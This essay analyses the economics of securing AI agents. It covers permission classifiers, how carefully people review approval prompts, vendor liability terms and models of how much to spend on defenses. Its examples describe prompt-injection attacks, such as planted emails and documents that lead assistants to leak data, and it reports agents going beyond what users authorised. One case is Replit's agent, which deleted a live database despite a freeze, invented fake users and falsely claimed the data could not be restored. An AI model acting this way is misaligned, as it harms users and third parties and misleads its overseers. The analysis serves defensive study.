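Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the classifier. For the rest, the first stage outputs a single token, either block or allow, and Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same input at more length and makes the final decision.

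In figures from March 2026, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% on a set from real sessions. That set contained only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

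These 52 actions were cases of overeagerness, not prompt injection. The agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. For example, an agent asked to clean up a proposed code change might overwrite the project's shared history. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Injected actions should be easier for the classifier to judge. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so text planted in them cannot reach it directly. If the agent tries to follow an instruction in a file to send passwords to an outside server, the classifier only has to compare that transfer with the user's request. A separate check scans incoming content and warns the agent about anything that looks like an injection.

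Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test this with 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models averaged a success rate of only 0.09% with neither the prompts nor the classifier, so nearly all the protection came from the models themselves. The attacks were also designed to target an older model, not auto mode. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an attack, published later that month, that worked in most of a small number of runs.

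Independent tests of ambiguous requests produced much worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. It used deliberately ambiguous tasks from a benchmark built to stress-test auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026). In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that it may delete only the user's own. The checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority.

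Most of these failures occurred because the rules were unstated. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up. After Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the scope, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Stronger models did not consistently help. The excessive actions all came from harmless requests, so the test does not measure how many injections the checkers miss.

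Users have an advantage when they know something they haven't stated, such as whose files to delete. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### How carefully do people review?

Independent researchers have found that users are far from careful when reviewing actions, though they usually do better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

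People's answers depended heavily on the action. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88.2% agreed, but only 20.6% let it post publicly that the user was traveling. Every prompt described its action in plain language, and people evidently considered the description. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a traveler could welcome the call. There were also only 18 prompts, so fatigue had little time to build up.

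Developers see many more prompts and admit to skimming them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. In a smaller survey of practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so they probably review requests less carefully than these figures suggest.

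More warnings about the risks may not help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

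Scrutiny also declined in a long-term study of code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while their comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved, in which case the reviewers were right to relax. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

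People also seem to be bad at noticing their own lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers supervise an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The programmers missed 43 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of those misses they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. A visible failure made them more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, and one in 11 when a single correct task came in between.

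### Better prompts take longer to read

Confirmation prompts can fail even when users read them carefully. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note planted in a supplier's document makes the agent copy the raw invoices into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both correct, so the user has no reason to refuse.

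Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers such requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four formats.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
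| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The extra information seems to account for most of the improvement. The final step only rearranged the facts and may have made no difference to unsafe approvals, since the uncertainty range for its effect includes zero. The volunteers faced an attack in every second request. A user who sees one attack in thousands of requests would probably read less carefully, whatever the format.

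### Ignoring prompts can be rational

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because the effort of following it is a far greater burden than the direct losses it prevents. Herley's examples included weak passwords and browser certificate warnings, but the argument also applies well to agents.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a user's time is worth $60 an hour and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the fullest prompt took 17 seconds longer than the short one and reduced unsafe approvals by 31 percentage points. Those 17 seconds are worth 28 cents. If a successful attack costs the user $1,000, the extra reading saves 0.31 × $1,000 ÷ 10,000, or about three cents per prompt on average. The extra reading is worthwhile only if an attack would cost the user more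 than about $9,000.

The user may also bear only a small part of the total loss from an attack. An attack that does $50,000 of harm would justify the extra 17 seconds if the user bore all of it, but not if nine-tenths fell on an employer or on people whose data was in the mailbox. It can therefore be reasonable for a user to click through prompts that the other people affected would want them to read.

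Vendors decide how often the agent asks for confirmation, but users spend the time responding. At 100 prompts a day, the extra 17 seconds per prompt add up to 28 minutes. This lost time is partly an externality, a loss that falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. It is only partly one because annoyed customers can leave, and Anthropic has since made the classifier the default in Claude Code.

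### When confirmation works

Herley's argument is much weaker for requests that are rare, high-stakes and easy to understand. If an agent asks once a week before making a large payment, careful reading takes a few seconds a week and could prevent a serious loss. The user may also know something that no classifier can check, such as whether the accountant really changed banks. OpenAI's check on outgoing data has some of these advantages because it appears only when the software detects a transfer.

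People seem to pay more attention when the stakes are obvious. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% with unexpected requests. But 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, and reading is how an attacker's text reaches the agent. Asking for confirmation before the agent opens each email or web page would not help much, since the user cannot know what the email or page contains until somebody opens it. Confirmation is more useful later, when the agent tries to send, pay or delete something.

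The prompt also has to be accurate. An injected agent might describe its action misleadingly, so Hossain and colleagues take the file and recipient from the software's record of the tool call and check again if either changes after approval. But when the violation depended on several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the fullest prompt, the same number as with the log.

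The evidence that showing fewer prompts helps is more mixed. In Anthropic's experiment, detection fell as prompts accumulated, but Yan found that reducing their number did not make people stricter. One group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing to allow each kind of action, forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything separately. Eleven prompts in a few minutes is still a lot, so prompts that appear once a week could still help. But the result suggests that vendors cannot make prompts rare just by letting users decide when the agent should ask.

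## Who bears the loss when an injected agent does harm?

Suppose an employee of a small consulting firm connects the inbox assistant to her work account. A stranger sends her an email containing instructions for the assistant to find confidential documents and send them to an outside address, and it does. The documents include a client's draft contract, a list of salaries and a message in which a friend describes an illness. The attacker ought to pay for the damage, but the victims will probably never find out who the attacker is. Each victim then bears the loss unless someone else has to compensate them.

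The employee may lose little money. She spends a few days changing passwords, and her boss may blame her for connecting the assistant. She could lose much more if the account were personal and the attacker used it to get into her bank account.

Her employer pays for most of the response. It has to work out what the assistant sent, hire lawyers, warn the people affected and placate the client. In Britain it also has to deal with the regulator. The security newsletter Secure Agentics explains that under British law a firm deploying an agent is the data controller, because it decides why and how the agent uses personal data. The firm therefore has to report the breach, and the vendor is at most a processor working for it.

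The contacts did not choose the assistant. The client may lose a deal if a competitor reads the draft contract, and no payment will make the friend's illness secret again. The contacts may not learn about the leak unless the employer tells them.

The vendor may lose nothing at first, since nobody broke into its systems and the employer is still paying for its subscription. Later, it may bear some of the total harm through damages, refunds or lost business. That fraction, the vendor's share of the loss, depends on its contracts, what the victims can prove and how customers react.

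### What a consumer can recover

If the mailbox were private, the employee would have to rely on the vendor's consumer terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, provide the service "as is", with no warranty that content will be secure. They exclude indirect and consequential losses, including lost data, and cap OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area have separate terms.

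OpenAI's terms also bar class actions and send most disputes to arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account. Users can still go to small claims court, but few will spend days pursuing a couple of hundred dollars, and they cannot share the effort with thousands of others who suffered the same attack.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, include a section that makes users responsible for the actions of "dots", its autonomous agents, and for the content they share. Users also have to set appropriate limits, review what the agents do and report payment errors to their bank. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors changes to terms of service, recorded the addition of this section between September 11 and October 17, 2026.

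Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 8, 2025) are harsher in some respects. They make the user responsible for "all Actions", exclude even direct damages, and cap Anthropic's liability at only six months of fees, again with a minimum of $100. The user also agrees to indemnify Anthropic (cover its costs) for claims arising from the use of the service or the service's actions. If the friend sued Anthropic over the leaked message, Anthropic could ask the user to pay.

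Google (2026) is slightly more generous in its general US terms, effective July 30. Its minimum cap is $200, it doesn't limit liability for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and disputes go to court. The table shows the caps for a free user and for someone who has paid an illustrative $20 a month for a year.

| Vendor | Cap, free user | Cap, paying user | Who indemnifies the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
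| OpenAI | $100 | $240 | Businesses and organizations |
| Anthropic | $100 | $120 | All users |
| Google | $200 | $240 | Businesses and organizations |

These are maximum amounts, and a user must first show that the vendor is liable to receive anything. Google, for instance, accepts liability only for breaches of its terms. If a vendor's terms promise very little about security, a security failure will rarely breach them.

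Microsoft's consumer terms for Copilot similarly offer no warranty and make customers responsible for any actions Copilot takes, according to Office Watch, a site for users of Microsoft's software. The terms also described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", which attracted ridicule in spring 2026. Microsoft told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was meant for all uses, and ITPro reported that Microsoft had confirmed the wording needed an update. New wording would not by itself make Microsoft pay for any losses.

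The responsibility clauses may not cover what an injected agent does. OpenAI's covers actions that agents take "on your behalf". Anthropic defines actions as things the service does on the user's behalf, based on the user's inputs, and Microsoft defines them as tasks that Copilot performs "on your behalf at your request". A user could argue that an assistant obeying a stranger's email fits none of these descriptions. The vendor would probably reply that the user asked the assistant to read the mail. Even if the user won, the cap would still apply unless the law overrode it, which all these vendors concede sometimes happens.

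### What an employer can recover

Business customers get stronger contractual promises than consumers do. In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will work largely as documented and commits to following a set of security measures. But the agreement caps total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except in cases such as gross negligence. The January 2026 version keeps this cap, according to ConductAtlas.

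Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 2025, have the same 12-month cap and exclude lost profits, lost business and lost data. Suppose the employer pays $30 a month for each of 200 employees, or $72,000 a year, and the leak costs it $500,000. It could recover at most about 14% of that. If most of the cost comes from losing the client, it might recover much less.

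As an exception, OpenAI's agreement lets the customer claim indirect losses too if OpenAI breaches its security measures or its duty of confidentiality, though the 12-month cap still applies. But it isn't clear that OpenAI breaches either promise when an agent obeys a planted email and nobody has broken into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for third-party content, and it could argue that this covers the planted email. An employer using Anthropic's service could cite Anthropic's duty to protect customers' inputs and outputs with reasonable care, but that claim would face the same cap.

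OpenAI accepts no liability to businesses for beta services, and it warns that these have not undergone the same security measures and audits as its other services. A business therefore has the least protection when it tries an agent feature that is still in beta.

The indemnities matter most if the client or the friend sues. Both vendors will defend business customers against claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but neither makes a similar promise about leaked data. Business customers indemnify OpenAI for claims related to their content, and Anthropic for claims related to their inputs or other data they provide. A mailbox full of other people's messages could well fall under both indemnities. So if the client sued the vendor, the vendor might be able to make the employer cover its costs.

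The caps do not apply to these indemnities, so the contract limits what the vendor owes the employer for a leak but not what the employer may owe the vendor for it. Under Anthropic's version, however, the customer doesn't have to pay to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of contract. Anthropic's indemnity is also narrower than Secure Agentics's description of it, which says it covers claims from customers' use of outputs.

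Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms for the Business Edition, in a version from December 2025, are the bluntest. They make the customer "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for all actions they perform. This makes it harder for a customer to argue that an injected action was not its own.

The largest buyers can negotiate a higher liability cap or a broader indemnity than the published terms offer. A consulting firm with 200 employees usually has to accept the published terms, and may not have read them. Secure Agentics describes a chief executive who assumed that his company could hold the model provider responsible if an agent went rogue. An employer who believes this has little reason to ask what the vendor does about instructions planted in emails.

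### Are these contracts unreasonable?

Vendors have a reasonable case for limiting their liability. The customer decides whether to connect a mailbox, a bank account or a hospital database, and the vendor often cannot know what an attack would cost. A firm that charges $20 a month cannot sensibly insure every user against unlimited losses. If it tried, careful users would pay more to cover careless ones, and the careless ones would have even less reason to read a confirmation prompt. Anthropic states in its consumer terms that it would not offer the service on the same terms without these limits.

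This argument works best for decisions that customers control, such as which accounts to connect, and badly for the design of the agent, which they cannot change. A cap based on fees also does not vary with how dangerous the product is, so removing the assistant's best defense leaves the cap unchanged.

The British data protection regulator seems to share part of this concern. According to Secure Agentics, the regulator's January 2026 report on agents concedes that making end users responsible for governance "is unlikely to be workable in all cases" and suggests that suppliers may eventually have to build in strong controls.

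The client and the friend never agreed to the vendor's terms, so the caps don't bind them and they could in principle sue for their whole loss. But they also have no contract to enforce, and Google's terms explicitly create no legal rights for other people. The friend would first have to find out that an agent had leaked her message, then persuade a court that the vendor owed her a duty of care and breached it.

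### What is known about actual harm

Researchers have repeatedly shown that these attacks can work. In 2025, Aim Security demonstrated EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. The browser company Brave attacked Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, with instructions hidden in images or in white text on a white background. According to the website Penchan, Comet could then read the user's Gmail, take a verification code and leak it. Brave makes a competing browser, but others could test the same weakness themselves.

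Demonstrations prove that a loss is possible but provide little evidence of how often losses happen. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. This is evidence that they are preparing attacks, but not that they have found victims or stolen money.

Some well-known agent disasters involved no attacker. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although the user, Jason Lemkin, had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Secure Agentics, the agent also invented a table of 4,000 fake users and at first claimed that nobody could restore the data. The incident shows how much damage an agent with broad access can do, but a count of prompt injections should exclude it. The count should also exclude the cyberattacks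 by AI agents that Swiss authorities confirmed in November 2026, unless injected text had hijacked those agents.

Public reports contain far fewer confirmed losses from indirect injection than demonstrations of it. Attacks may still be rare because ordinary phishing continues to work, many agents have limited access, and the leading vendors have trained their models to resist injection. Victims may also not notice the attacks. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, while someone who steals documents through an assistant has every reason to stay quiet. A shortage of reports is therefore weaker evidence that attacks are rare for injection than it would be for ransomware.

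Security companies' figures need particular care. A firm that sells filters may count every suspicious instruction it detects, including researchers' tests, jokes and attempts that no agent would have followed. Such a count can show whether attempts are becoming more common, but nobody can estimate losses from it without knowing how many attempts succeeded and what they cost. The sellers also benefit from alarm. Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells agent controls to banks, told Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection. His claim matches what OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have written. But when Constantin asked what had triggered a stop or a human approval at a customer, McNeil declined to discuss individual customers.

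### Why an injection is hard to prove

The employee in the example got the summary she asked for, so she has no reason to check her sent mail, and a capable attacker could have the assistant delete the outgoing message. If the attacker steals a password and uses it four months later, she may suspect a phishing email, a careless colleague or a breach at some other company. The client knows only that a competitor seems to have seen its draft.

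Outside records may point to the wrong culprit, because the assistant works through the user's account. A mail server records the assistant's email as an authorized message from the user. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted by MIT, notes that web requests from the browser agent Comet seem to come from the user's home internet address. It also cites outside reports that Comet identifies itself to websites in the same way as an ordinary Chrome browser. A shop investigating a fraudulent order might therefore find only records that look like a customer shopping from home.

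In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity on October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet's agents were "disguised or obscured" and argued that service providers need transparency to monitor agents. Amazon isn't a neutral party, since it has commercial reasons to control who shops in its store. But its practical point is right, because a website that can't distinguish an agent from its user can't distinguish a hijacked agent from the user either.

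If the employee does suspect the assistant, she has to show that it followed a planted instruction rather than making a mistake, as Replit's agent did. The best evidence is a record of everything in the model's context and every tool call it made, which the vendor may hold or may have deleted. Running the task again may not reproduce the failure, because the model's output varies and the attacker may have changed the web page. Asking the agent for an explanation is not much help either. Replit's agent said it had "panicked", which does not identify the cause.

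Businesses have somewhat better evidence. According to OpenAI's service terms, administrators of its Enterprise product may be able to access logs of how employees use it, and Deliverance AI sells an audit trail designed to reveal tampering. Logs help only if they include what the agent read as well as what it did. They can also hurt the employer's case, such as by showing that somebody approved the transfer or ignored a warning.

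Each of these obstacles reduces what the vendor can expect to pay, and they multiply. Take a consumer who loses $5,000, with invented odds. She notices the loss half of the time, traces a fifth of the losses she notices to the agent, and pursues a quarter of those. If she always wins and receives the maximum of $240, the vendor pays an average of

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 × $240 = $6,

which is 0.12% of the harm. Abolishing the cap would raise the average to $125, still only 2.5%. Perfect tracing with the cap in place would raise it to $30. With perfect tracing and no cap, the average would be $625, or an eighth of the harm. A reform that improves only the contract or only the evidence would therefore leave the vendor paying very little in damages.

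### What the vendor loses anyway

Besides paying damages, the vendor loses staff time and revenue after a serious attack. Its engineers have to stop their other work to find and repair the weakness, and its staff have to answer worried customers, some of whom want refunds or leave.

Losing a business customer can easily cost a vendor more than paying that customer the maximum damages. In the earlier example, the employer pays $72,000 a year and can recover at most that amount in damages. If the employer would otherwise have stayed for three more years and half of its fees were profit, its departure costs the vendor $108,000. If ten similar customers hear about the attack and leave too, the vendor loses more than $1 million, and the liability cap doesn't limit that loss.

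Public embarrassment seems to influence vendors. After the database incident, Replit's chief executive apologized publicly, and the company added a planning-only mode and separated test data more strictly from live data. In November 2025, Perplexity showed Comet's users more of what the assistant was doing and required permission before it logged in to sites or completed purchases. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* presents this as a response to growing concern about browser agents. Perplexity may have planned some of these changes anyway, and permission requests are cheap and leave users with much of the work.

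Large vendors probably have the most to lose. Google and Microsoft sell office software and cloud services to many of the same companies that might buy their agents, so a scandal over one assistant could endanger much bigger contracts. A start-up with few customers and little money has less to protect, and it may go bankrupt before anyone collects damages. But customers who depend on a large vendor for email, documents and logins will find it harder to leave, so although Google or Microsoft could in theory lose a lot of business, they may lose it slowly.

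Harm also damages a vendor's reputation only if somebody connects it to the product. The attack on the consulting firm does the vendor no harm if everyone blames a phishing email. Researchers partly make up for this by publishing attacks before there are known victims, so a weakness can hurt a vendor's reputation before anyone has traced a loss to it. But researchers have more reason to study well-known products, and a demonstration does the most damage when it is easy to film. Publicity also depends on the victim. Lemkin could tell a large audience what Replit's agent had done to his database, but the friend whose illness leaked has no such audience and may not want the attention.

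## When does it pay a vendor to leave a defense out?

A vendor deciding whether to isolate the inbox assistant from strangers' emails has to weigh the certain cost of the defense against uncertain losses from attacks. It pays to leave the defense out when it costs more than the vendor's share of the losses it is expected to prevent. Some defenses that meet this condition would save everyone together far more than they cost, and others aren't worth buying at all.

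### The vendor's sums and society's

The decision depends on seven quantities. The amounts of money are averages per user per year.

- L is the harm that the defense prevents, counting everybody's losses.
- s is the vendor's share of the loss.
- e is the share that falls on third parties. The rest, 1 − s − e, falls on the buyer, meaning the user or the deployer.
- t is the fraction of the buyer's own harm that buyers notice and will pay to avoid.
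- c is the cost of running the defense.
- r is the revenue the vendor loses because the product has become slower or less capable.
- u is the value to users of the usefulness they lose.

The vendor comes out ahead by adding the defense if

sL + t(1 − s − e)L ≥ c + r.

The first term is the vendor's own saving. The second is what buyers will pay for their own protection, either through a higher price or by choosing this product over a rival's. Society as a whole gains if

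L ≥ c + u.

The second condition leaves out lost revenue because a customer who switches to a rival only moves the money to another company, whereas lost usefulness is a loss to society as a whole.

Suppose one user in 1,000 suffers a successful attack each year, each attack does $20,000 of harm, and isolation stops 80% of them. These figures and the ones below are invented. The expected harm is $20 per user, so L is $16. The defense costs $2 to run and loses the vendor $4 of revenue, and users value the lost usefulness at $5. The vendor bears 15% of the harm, buyers bear 50%, and third parties bear 35%. Buyers can't tell a well-defended agent from a weak one, so t is zero.

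The defense would save society $16 at a cost of $7, but it would save the vendor only $2.40 at a cost of $6. The vendor therefore skips a defense that is worth having. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Harm avoided (L) | Vendor's gain | Vendor's cost | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $16.00 | $2.40 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| Vendor bears 37.5% of the harm | $16.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
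| Buyers pay to avoid 45% of their own harm | $16.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| Lost revenue is only $0.40 | $16.00 | $2.40 | $2.40 | $9.00 |
| One victim in 5,000 users | $3.20 | $0.48 | $6.00 | −$3.80 |

In the three middle rows, the vendor just breaks even on the defense, so any further change in the same direction would persuade it to add one. In the last row, the vendor rightly skips the defense.

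With the original costs and shares, the vendor and society disagree only when L is between $7 and $40, or between about one victim in 2,300 users and one in 400. In that range, adding the defense benefits society but not the vendor. If attacks are rarer, leaving the defense out is sensible, and if they are more common, the vendor will add it out of self-interest.

The figures needed to place a real product in this range are hard to find. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, concede that nobody has measured the average harm from an unreviewed action by an agent in real use.

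The number of users matters too, because the vendor spreads its engineering costs over them. If isolation takes $5 million to build and lasts five years, it adds $1 a year to c for a vendor with a million users and $100 for a vendor with 10,000. A small vendor could therefore be right to leave out a defense that a large vendor ought to include.

### Harm that falls on other people

In the example, $5.60 of the $16 falls on third parties, such as the friend whose illness was revealed by a leak from someone else's mailbox. Better-informed buyers would not solve this problem. If buyers noticed all of their own risk and paid to avoid it, the vendor would add the defense once L reached $9.23. That is far below $40 but still above society's $7, because neither the vendor nor the buyer pays for third parties' losses.

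In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop their computers being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Someone buying an assistant may likewise pay to protect her bank account but pay nothing to protect her contacts.

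Some third-party harm also costs the buyer money. If the client whose contract leaked stops hiring the consulting firm, the firm loses revenue, so it has a reason to care about the client's data. That part of the harm belongs in the buyer's share rather than in e. The friend has no business to withdraw from the buyer, so the friend's harm stays in e.

An injected agent can also harm people whose data it never touches. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a manufacturer's purchasing agent that can place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's web page contains text telling the agent to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows this instruction and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order was at the limit, the manufacturer overpaid by about 333,000 rupees, and the rival lost up to 1.7 million rupees in sales. The rival would lose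 less than that in profit, but it had no say in the manufacturer's decision to use an agent and may never learn why the orders stopped.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The harm from a leaked mailbox can be all three.

Anderson's best evidence that the vendor's share of the losses matters comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually had widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The countries differed in other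 ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the burden of proof, but it suggests that having to pay for failures changes which defenses firms choose, not just how many.

A firm can also spend money on "security" that mainly shifts losses to other people, which Anderson calls dumping risk. Suppose a vendor adds confirmation prompts that stop only 10% of attacks, but the record of the user's approval lowers the vendor's share of the remaining harm from 15% to 10%. With $20 of expected harm per user, the vendor's expected loss falls from $3.00 to $1.80. Of that $1.20 saving, 30 cents comes from preventing harm and 90 cents from shifting it to others. If the prompts cost the vendor $1 in lost revenue and waste $3 of the user's time, adding them benefits the vendor but leaves society worse off. Poor incentives can therefore lead vendors to use too many prompts as well as too little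 isolation.

### Why it can pay to ship first

Anderson also explains why the lost revenue r may be very large in a young market. Many information products become more valuable as more people use them. They cost a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy, and switching is expensive for customers who have learned a product and bought others that work with it. These conditions favor one or two dominant firms, so a vendor that arrives late may never catch up. Anderson considers the approach of "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such markets.

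In the worked example, the $4 of lost revenue might come from 5% of customers leaving, each worth $80 a year. If they would have stayed for five years, losing them costs the vendor up to $20 per current user. The vendor would then add the defense at launch only if L reached about $147, compared with $40 when it considers only one year.

Once customers have connected their accounts and built their work around the agent, they will put up with more inconvenience, so r falls, and the vendor can add defenses in version 3 that it left out of version 1. But these customers also can't easily leave after an attack, so the vendor's share of the loss falls along with r, and the vendor may not add the promised defenses.

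Software platforms also have to attract outside developers. Anderson argues that this is why Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, and why application developers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. Mandatory security would have made the developers' work harder and the platform less valuable to them. An agent vendor that wants hundreds of firms to connect their services has a similar reason not to require each firm to specify which data may go where, even though some isolation designs need such rules.

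Agents fit this theory only partly. An inbox assistant does not become much more useful when other people use it too, and a customer can replace a simple assistant more easily than an operating system. The theory fits better for an agent that depends on many outside services and has stored years of a company's instructions.

Lost revenue also depends on what rivals do. If only one vendor's assistant asks before paying a new supplier, annoyed customers can switch to a rival. Switching doesn't help them if every vendor's assistant asks, so r may then be close to zero. Each vendor might therefore prefer that all vendors have the defense, yet refuse to add it first. Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure among AI developers, where a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

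### How much security is worth buying?

So far the vendor has faced a yes-or-no choice, but with many defenses it can also choose how much to do. For example, it can train its model on more attacks or hire more people to look for weaknesses. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much a firm should spend in such cases.

Let v be the probability that an attempted attack succeeds without extra spending, and S(z) the probability after the firm spends z. Let D be the firm's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. The firm chooses z to maximize

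[v − S(z)] × D − z.

A vendor should keep spending on a defense until the next dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. If even the first dollar prevents less than that, the vendor should spend nothing.

Gordon and Loeb study two families of functions for S. One member of the first family is S(z) = v / (αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. The best amount to spend is then

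z = (√(αvD) − 1) / α,

or zero if αvD is at most 1. They give an example with α = 0.00001, D = $400,000 and v = 1. The firm should spend $100,000, which halves the probability of a successful attack and so saves $200,000.

This example assumes that the firm bears the whole loss. If it bears half, D is $200,000 and the formula gives only $41,421. If it bears a quarter or less, it spends nothing. A firm that bears 15% of the loss therefore buys no security, rather than 15% of the right amount, because even the first dollar it spent would save it less than a dollar. Real vendors train their models against injection, so either they expect to lose more than the firm in this example or their first dollars buy much more protection.

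Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both families of functions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without the extra security, and often should spend much less. Darapaneni and colleagues go too far when they apply this limit to agents and conclude that a firm spending more than about a third of the expected harm on controls is "over-insuring". Gordon and Loeb proved the limit only for those two families and assumed that a new defense has no fixed costs. Isolation has large fixed costs, and a half-built isolation system may protect nobody. If isolation costs $10 per user and prevents $16 of a $20 expected loss, it is worth buying even though it costs half the expected loss.

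A second finding applies better to AI agents. In the second family of functions, highly vulnerable information is very expensive to protect, and a firm may do best by concentrating on moderately vulnerable information. With the same α and D, it should spend money only if v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. An agent that reads email, web pages and shared files might be similarly expensive to protect. A filter for web pages prevents little harm if attackers can switch to email, so the vendor should consider how much the filter would reduce the expected loss, not just how vulnerable the agent is.

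Gordon and Loeb also assume a fixed number of attempted attacks, but attackers can choose their targets. If one vendor's defense diverts attackers to a rival's users, the vendor gains more than society does. The defense may instead make such attacks less profitable in general, in which case the rival's users benefit without paying for it. Gordon and Loeb's model also excludes catastrophic losses, and because it covers a single period, it leaves out the first-mover advantage that Anderson emphasizes.

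Deployers face a similar choice about how many of an agent's actions to review. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, reviewing one action costs k, an unreviewed action does expected harm h, and errors spread further when more actions go unreviewed. If a is the unreviewed share and g measures the spread, the average cost per action is

k(1 − a) + ha(1 + ga).

When h is less than k, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is (k − h) / (2gh), up to a maximum of 1. If g is 1.5 and h is 80% of the cost of a review, the deployer should review about 92% of actions. But if half of the harm falls on other people and the deployer ignores that half, it treats h as 40% of the review cost and reviews only half of the actions. The model assumes that a review always prevents the harm, which is optimistic because people often approve dangerous requests.

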